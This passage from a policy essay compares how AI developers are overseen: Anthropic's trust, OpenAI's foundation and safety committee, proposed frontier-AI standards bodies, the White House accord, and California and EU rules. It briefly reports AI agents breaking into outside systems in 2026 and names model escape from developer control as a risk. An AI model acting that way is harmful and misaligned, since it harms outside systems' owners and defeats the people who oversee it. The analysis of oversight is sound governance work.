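The founders manage the company, so the people the board oversees now choose a minority of its members, a smaller share than banks elect on the boards of the Reserve Banks. But the founders have some influence over the search for candidates too. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuse it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee. The trust still makes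 the final choice for its own seats, but a list of candidates can influence that choice, as it did at the Reserve Banks.

The founders' votes could also protect the trust from other shareholders. Suppose that an override still took 75% of the votes and that the founders' 50.1% counted towards that total. Nobody could then override the trust without the founders, and the founders would need just under half of the remaining votes to override it themselves. Investors would be less of a threat to the trust, but the trust would depend more on the seven founders, who have good reason to resist it if it ever opposed them.

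The founders may deserve that confidence. They left OpenAI partly over how it handled safety, and they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. An outside investor who bought control might care much less about the risks. Still, the arrangement works best if the founders and the trustees agree, and the trust was supposed to matter when they disagree.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once most of them have left and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. If someone with no commitment to the trust's purpose acquired its shares, the company's rules would still require directors to respect the public benefit.

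### OpenAI's foundation after 2025

OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control over the business, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. Both states supervise charities. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

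Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, set conditions before she agreed not to oppose the plan. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors, who must balance the two. OpenAI must also notify her office of major changes to its governance. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, obtained similar commitments.

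The foundation looks much less independent when one compares its board with the company's. At the restructuring, every company director, including Altman, also sat on the foundation's board, and only one foundation director, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, did not sit on the company's. The right to remove the company's directors is a weak safeguard when it belongs to those same directors. Jennings gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board, but the others would still have a large majority.

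The foundation also has a financial interest that Anthropic's trust lacks. It plans to fund charitable work with its OpenAI shares, so a delay that lowers the company's value reduces what the foundation can give away. Its directors might sincerely think the money would do more good than the delay.

The most useful protection is the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs. It can require OpenAI to make a model safer or stop its release, even if the company's own risk rules would allow the release. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receive the information its directors get. But when OpenAI restructured, the committee had only four members, and all of them except Kolter were also directors of the company.

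| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose its first members? | Anthropic's board | They came from the board of the old nonprofit |
| Who chooses new ones? | The trustees, after consulting the company | The foundation's board |
| Which company directors does it choose? | A majority | All |
| Does it gain if the company's value rises? | No | Yes |
| Who can take it to court? | The company and some shareholders | The attorneys general |
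| Can it stop a model itself? | No | Yes, through its safety committee |

Both companies paused some of their training or testing in 2026 after their AI agents broke into outside systems. The companies announced the pauses themselves, and it isn't clear what part the trustees or the safety committee played. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told La Nación that the real test would come when the public benefit becomes costly. A pause that managers accept is not evidence that an overseer could impose one over their objections.

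### A vote to delay a model

Suppose a company is about to release a model when a late test suggests it could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. The managers think their safeguards are good enough, and they will release the model unless someone stops them. Releasing it on time would bring in several billion dollars, and a rival will release a similar model next month.

At Anthropic, the trustees can't stop the release themselves, so the company's directors decide. On a board of seven where the trust chose four members, all four would have to vote for a delay if the other three voted for release. If each has a 70% chance of doing so and they decide independently, the delay passes only 24% of the time. Even at 90% each, it passes 66% of the time. A bare majority fails if one of its members votes the other way, and shareholders have the same problem on the boards of large German companies.

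The founders might not all support release. If one of them has an even chance of voting for the delay, and the trust's directors each have a 90% chance, the delay's chance of passing rises to 80%. This calculation assumes that the directors vote independently, but they will have read the same test report, so they are more likely to agree with each other.

If the vote fails because one of the trust's directors sided with the managers, the trust can remove her and elect someone else. But the trustees first have to learn about the vote, agree to act and find a replacement. That might take weeks, and the model could be released by then. The power to replace directors is better suited to changing how the company behaves over several years than to stopping a particular release.

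At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could order the delay without asking the company's board. If it has four members and decides by majority, three must vote for the delay, because a tie would let the release go ahead. If each member has a 70% chance of voting for the delay, the committee orders it 65% of the time. If each has a 90% chance, it does so 95% of the time. The committee does better than Anthropic's board in this example mainly because no managers sit on it.

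Altman and the other directors could then ask the foundation's board to change the membership of its own committee. If most of that board's members also direct the company, they would be deciding whether to uphold a restriction on themselves. But if they replaced committee members for doing their job, they would have to explain why to two attorneys general, and this may be the committee's best protection.

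The managers could also use threats to resign, which worked at OpenAI in November 2023. OpenAI's staff could make that threat again, and Anthropic's founders could make it without casting any of their votes. Whether enough employees would follow them depends on what the employees know about the test. A committee that can publish its reasons is more likely to keep employees than one that asks them to take its word about the danger, as OpenAI's directors did when they dismissed Altman.

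## Seats for AI companies on a standards body for frontier AI

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation each oversee one company. In the summer of 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for outside bodies that would cover every developer of frontier models, the most capable AI models. Their plans differ mainly in who would sit on the board and whether the board could stop a release. By early December, none had produced a working body.

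The companies had a recent reason to want a standards body, because the US government could evidently stop a model and no company could tell in advance how to avoid that. In June the government used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established rules. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had vetted.

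### The board Hassabis proposed

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation. The federal government would oversee the body and the industry would provide most of its money. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, whose developers publish models for anyone to download. Hassabis told Axios that most members should be independent, with the others from industry, government and open source.

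If independent members were a majority of the whole board, that would be stricter than FINRA's rule, which only requires public governors to outnumber the industry's. But Hassabis left open who would appoint them and what would count as independence. He suggested winners of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the three winners in 2018, spent years working for Google and Meta respectively. Hinton later became one of the industry's best-known critics, so a former job doesn't determine how someone will vote. Still, under a rule like the one for Britain's embryo authority, someone with that history would count as a professional, not a lay member.

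Under the plan, companies would at first voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release, and the new body would test them for dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

In the first, voluntary stage, a company could release a model that had failed the tests, but in the second, compulsory stage, a failed model would be kept off the American market. Hassabis expects the second stage to follow quickly once the tests work. If the board decides when they work, its industry members will help determine how long their own companies can keep releasing models that fail.

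Yoshua Bengio, the third winner of the 2018 award and now head of the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, objected to this part of the plan. Kahn reports that he saw the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a clear and precise route to compulsory ones, and independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. A statutory deadline would meet his first demand better than a promise from the board, because the companies couldn't vote to postpone it.

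### How much a few company seats could do

Suppose the board has 13 members: seven independents, four from AI companies, one from the government and one from the open-source community. One of the four companies wants to release a model against the staff's advice. Approval requires seven votes, and each of the nine members from outside the companies has a 30% chance of favouring release.

If all 13 members were independent and equally inclined to vote against release, the model would have a 6% chance of approval. If the four company members all vote for release, they need only three of the other nine votes, and the chance rises to 54%. An independent majority therefore can't be relied on to stop the model, because at least seven of the nine independents would have to vote against it.

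If the applicant's own member had to abstain, the three remaining company members would need four of the other nine for a majority of the votes cast, and their chance of getting them would fall to 27%. The three might not support a rival's model, since it could take their customers, but each will want approval for its own company's model within months, which gives them a reason to trade favours.

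Company seats could also lead the board to block a competitor's safe model. Suppose a newcomer with no seat applies to release a safe model, and each of the nine outsiders on the board has a 70% chance of favouring it. A board of 13 such outsiders would approve it 94% of the time. If the other four seats belong to company members who vote against it, approval falls to 46%.

In September, Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. As a competitor, Gomez has an interest too, but his worry is the one Stigler had about industries that seek regulation to keep rivals out.

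Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, an exemption that covers most start-ups and universities. But the body would decide where the frontier begins by setting threshold scores on a changing set of benchmarks. Changing the thresholds could bring a small rival under the rules or let a large member escape them.

If an AI standards body worked like FINRA, whose governors leave individual cases to staff and hearing panels, its board might never vote on a particular model. It would instead set the pass mark, approve the budget and choose the chief executive. Making each company abstain on its own models wouldn't help, because all the companies gain from an easier pass mark. The fishery councils' recusal rule likewise doesn't cover interests that members share. Hassabis would also have the companies help design the first tests, although he wants the body to develop secret ones later so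 that nobody can train a model to pass them.

### A version under the SEC

The Trump administration was considering something similar. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, cited unnamed people who said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan. The report left unclear how the regulator would be funded and what precise role the SEC would have.

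Kahn points out that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. It seems an odd supervisor for AI, though, and would need to hire people who understood the tests before it could usefully question the new body's decisions.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the plan would have let both technology and financial companies help set safety standards. That is a little closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, because banks fear AI-assisted hacking and would have reason to oppose weak tests for it. But banks have less at stake in whether a model can help make a pathogen, and they also buy AI products and invest in AI companies.

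### The companies' own plan

On 15 September, OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, The Straits Times reported. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

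Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order reportedly failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). A Chinese account of the same reporting, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then reportedly told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government got involved.

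According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the authority would write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, spell out what the companies' voluntary promises require in practice, set the qualifications for independent auditors, and support outside groups that test models before release. The working group was still debating whether the authority should also test models itself, alongside the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some members thought the Center lacked the resources to test models thoroughly.

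The same report says the people the working group had considered included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, for chair, and Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, who advised the Trump and Biden administrations respectively, for chief executive. Some people on the list had not yet heard from the group, according to 李. Although none of them is an obvious industry delegate, the group making the choice represents the three companies, so the first leaders would owe their positions to the firms they oversee, as the first members of Meta's Oversight Board did.

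Qualified outsiders are hard to find. Paul Christiano, a respected safety researcher and possible scientific adviser, advises the Commerce Department's centre and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. He would know a lot about testing models, but he would also belong to the body that controls one of the three founding companies. The administration has gone to the other extreme in avoiding industry ties. Kahn reports that it replaced its first choice to run the Commerce Department's centre because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the replacement resigned after about three months.

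Without a law behind it, the authority could bind only companies that agreed to join. According to 李, Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to join the first round of evaluations, though the standards might apply to them later. If Zuckerberg did help to stop the federal version, he also helped Meta avoid the only kind of body that could have forced it to take part. Stan notes that the authority's enforcement powers were still undefined. By early December, the three companies had not published a charter or named a board.

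### A regulator that answers to the president

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for a stronger body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes his proposal as a federal agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that could block the release of models from the agency's first day. AI companies would have no seats, but they might still do much of the testing, because few people outside them know how to test a frontier model. The FAA left most of the checking on the 737 MAX to Boeing's employees.

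A draft law that Anthropic shared with members of Congress would give the government a much narrower power than the comparison with the FAA suggests. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), which the law firm Baker Botts published in November, only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

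Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger of this kind. Requiring the government to go to court would protect companies from arbitrary orders, which Anthropic has good reason to want after what happened in June. It would also put the burden of proof on the government while the model was on sale or about to go on sale.

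Stavros Gadinis, the law professor who compared Anthropic's directors with Twitter's, thinks any federal agency would have a worse problem. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, cites the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which lets the president dismiss the head of every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. Whoever regulated AI would therefore work for the White House. The audit regulator's chair has been removed early under two successive presidents, which supports his argument. A judge is harder to dismiss, but under Anthropic's draft the judge could act only if a department run by the president's appointee asked.

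Gadinis would model an AI standards body on the one that writes international accounting standards. That body began in 1973 as a committee in London set up by professional associations, which he calls a club. The SEC refused to recognise its rules, and in 2001 it became a board whose full-time members gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. In 2009 securities regulators from several countries gained the power to approve the foundation's trustees, who appoint the board. Gadinis describes this as a veto over who sits on the board, though the regulators' control is indirect. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

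This arrangement gives governments a say over who chooses the members without letting any one president dismiss them. It didn't fully protect the accounting board from pressure. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the board hurriedly relaxed a rule on how banks value their assets because European governments threatened to rewrite it themselves. Those governments had no seats on the board, but they could refuse to apply its standards.

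An AI board would be weaker than the accounting board, because no stock exchange or securities regulator yet requires AI companies to follow its rules. A company that fails an audit can still release its model unless somebody with legal power has made passing compulsory. Gadinis may still be right that good standards can come before a law, as he thinks happened with the EU's AI Act.

### Keeping company money out of the standards

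In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy worry more about money than about the president. They compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators with the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 crisis. FINRA's public majority only partly reassures them, because public members can develop conflicts of interest over time and shift the board's attention away from the public. They call this "composition drift".

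One proposal would split the work into three separately financed parts: specifications, testing equipment and evaluation. AI companies would not fund the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. They would instead pay for shared testing equipment that every evaluator could use. American fishing limits follow a similar principle, since the industry can argue about how to divide the catch but cannot set a total above the scientists' limit.

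Neutral funding is hard to find. A compulsory fee, like the one that pays for the audit regulator, would still come from AI companies, although they couldn't withhold it. Congress could fund the standards body instead, but it could also cut the funding after an election. Writing specifications costs far less than testing large models, so a foundation or a group of governments might be able to afford it.

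Independent experts, including Bengio, led the drafting of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general AI models. AI companies commented on the drafts but had no vote. Campaigners complained that the biggest developers had better access to the drafters than anyone else, and Meta refused to sign the code. This suggests that standards can be technically competent without industry seats, but removing those seats may not remove the industry's influence.

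### The White House accord

The first agreement that the big developers signed was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which didn't create a standards body. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and adds no new regulatory requirement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

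The accord's text is only 308 words long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess it. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

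Under the accord, each company's board sets up the committee, so the committee's independence depends on who elects the directors. Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can choose every director, including those who will oversee the company's AI. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. OpenAI's foundation already has a committee that can stop a release, but none of the accord's four commitments requires the other companies to give their committees that power.

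Each company also chooses its auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to parts of the system it expects to pass. The gaps Desai describes are real, though her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications.

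After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for US tech companies. According to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik that quotes the White House statement, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of December. By the same date, they will publish a timetable for technical controls that keep models from getting into other systems unexpectedly. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place.

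The auditors will therefore arrive before the standards are due. They can report whether a company's monitoring works, but without standards it will be harder to tell whether the monitoring is good enough. The signatories also plan to meet and agree on best practices among themselves. This gives them some of the influence they would have had on a standards body, but with no one from outside the industry taking part.

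David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told reporters that the accord was no substitute for law and left the companies a lot of freedom. He also said in Emirates 24/7's *AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to police itself* that only weeks now separate generations of models. An auditor who reports once a year could miss several generations.

### Who approves the auditors

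California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk.

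Three bodies could therefore control who works as an AI auditor. California will keep its registry, Anthropic's draft bill would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department, and the three companies' planned authority would set auditors' qualifications. Under that authority, companies would help decide who is fit to inspect them and then choose an inspector from that group. If Congress passed Anthropic's bill, it would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, which could weaken California's rules.

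A public registry keeps out audit firms that are plainly unqualified or have obvious conflicts, but it doesn't stop a developer from hiring the most lenient firm on the list. Brokerage firms did something similar in arbitration, where they were better than their customers at spotting friendly arbitrators on a randomly generated list. Assigning auditors at random, as the EU and Canada plan to do with investment judges, would keep developers from choosing lenient ones, provided enough firms had the skill to audit a frontier model.

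In November Newsom published recommendations that go further. The state would set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and release, and have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If adopted, the recommendations would move the choice of standards from the companies to officials who answer to California's voters, though a single state may struggle to enforce those standards if the federal government opposes them.

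### Europe's two panels

Under the EU's AI Act, an advisory forum includes members from industry, start-ups, universities and civil society, with a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. A separate scientific panel has up to 60 experts, who must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, selects the members of both, so a company can apply for a place on the forum but has no right to appoint a member.

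The forum can only advise, so the industry can share what it knows but cannot outvote anyone. Norway and Iceland give their fishermen a similar role. The scientific panel has a little more power. If its experts suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can formally alert the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can eventually order the company to restrict or withdraw the model.

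Requiring independence narrows the choice of experts, because so many of the best-informed people work for the companies or recently did. Those who qualify may also know less about an unreleased model than its developers do. The panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a company, which solves part of that problem but takes time. The company can release a general-purpose model in Europe without anyone's approval, so the panel's alert may come after people have begun to use it.

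### A release that the staff advise against

Suppose a company wants to release a model next week, and the people who tested it advise against it. The table shows what would happen under each arrangement. "Undecided" means the proposal's backers have not publicly settled the point.

| Arrangement | Who decides? | Who can remove them? | What if nobody acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | The company | Whoever elects the company's directors | The company releases the model |
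| Hassabis's body, compulsory stage | The new body, but whether its board votes is undecided | Undecided | The model stays off the US market |
| The three companies' planned authority | Undecided, but probably the company | Undecided | Probably release |
| White House accord | The company, while a committee of its board receives reports | Whoever elects the company's directors | The company releases the model |
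| Amodei's federal agency | The agency | The president | Undecided |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Congress can impeach the judge, and the president can dismiss the commerce secretary | The company releases the model |
| Gadinis's standard-setter | Auditors report, but who could stop a release is undecided | Undecided for AI | Undecided |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission | The company releases the model |

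Only the second stage of Hassabis's plan clearly keeps a model off the market until somebody approves it. Company seats could do the most damage at that stage, because the board would control the approval that every company needs. A seat is worth less on a body that can only advise.

Where the default is release, the staff's best hope is often that other people learn of their advice, because customers might then hesitate, employees might object, and a government might intervene. But under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the companies have not committed to publishing what they find. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy add that some findings could be too dangerous to publish, since a precise account of how a model can break into a power grid would help an attacker. A body could still announce, without saying why, that it had advised against a release, if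 its charter let the staff do so without the company's permission.
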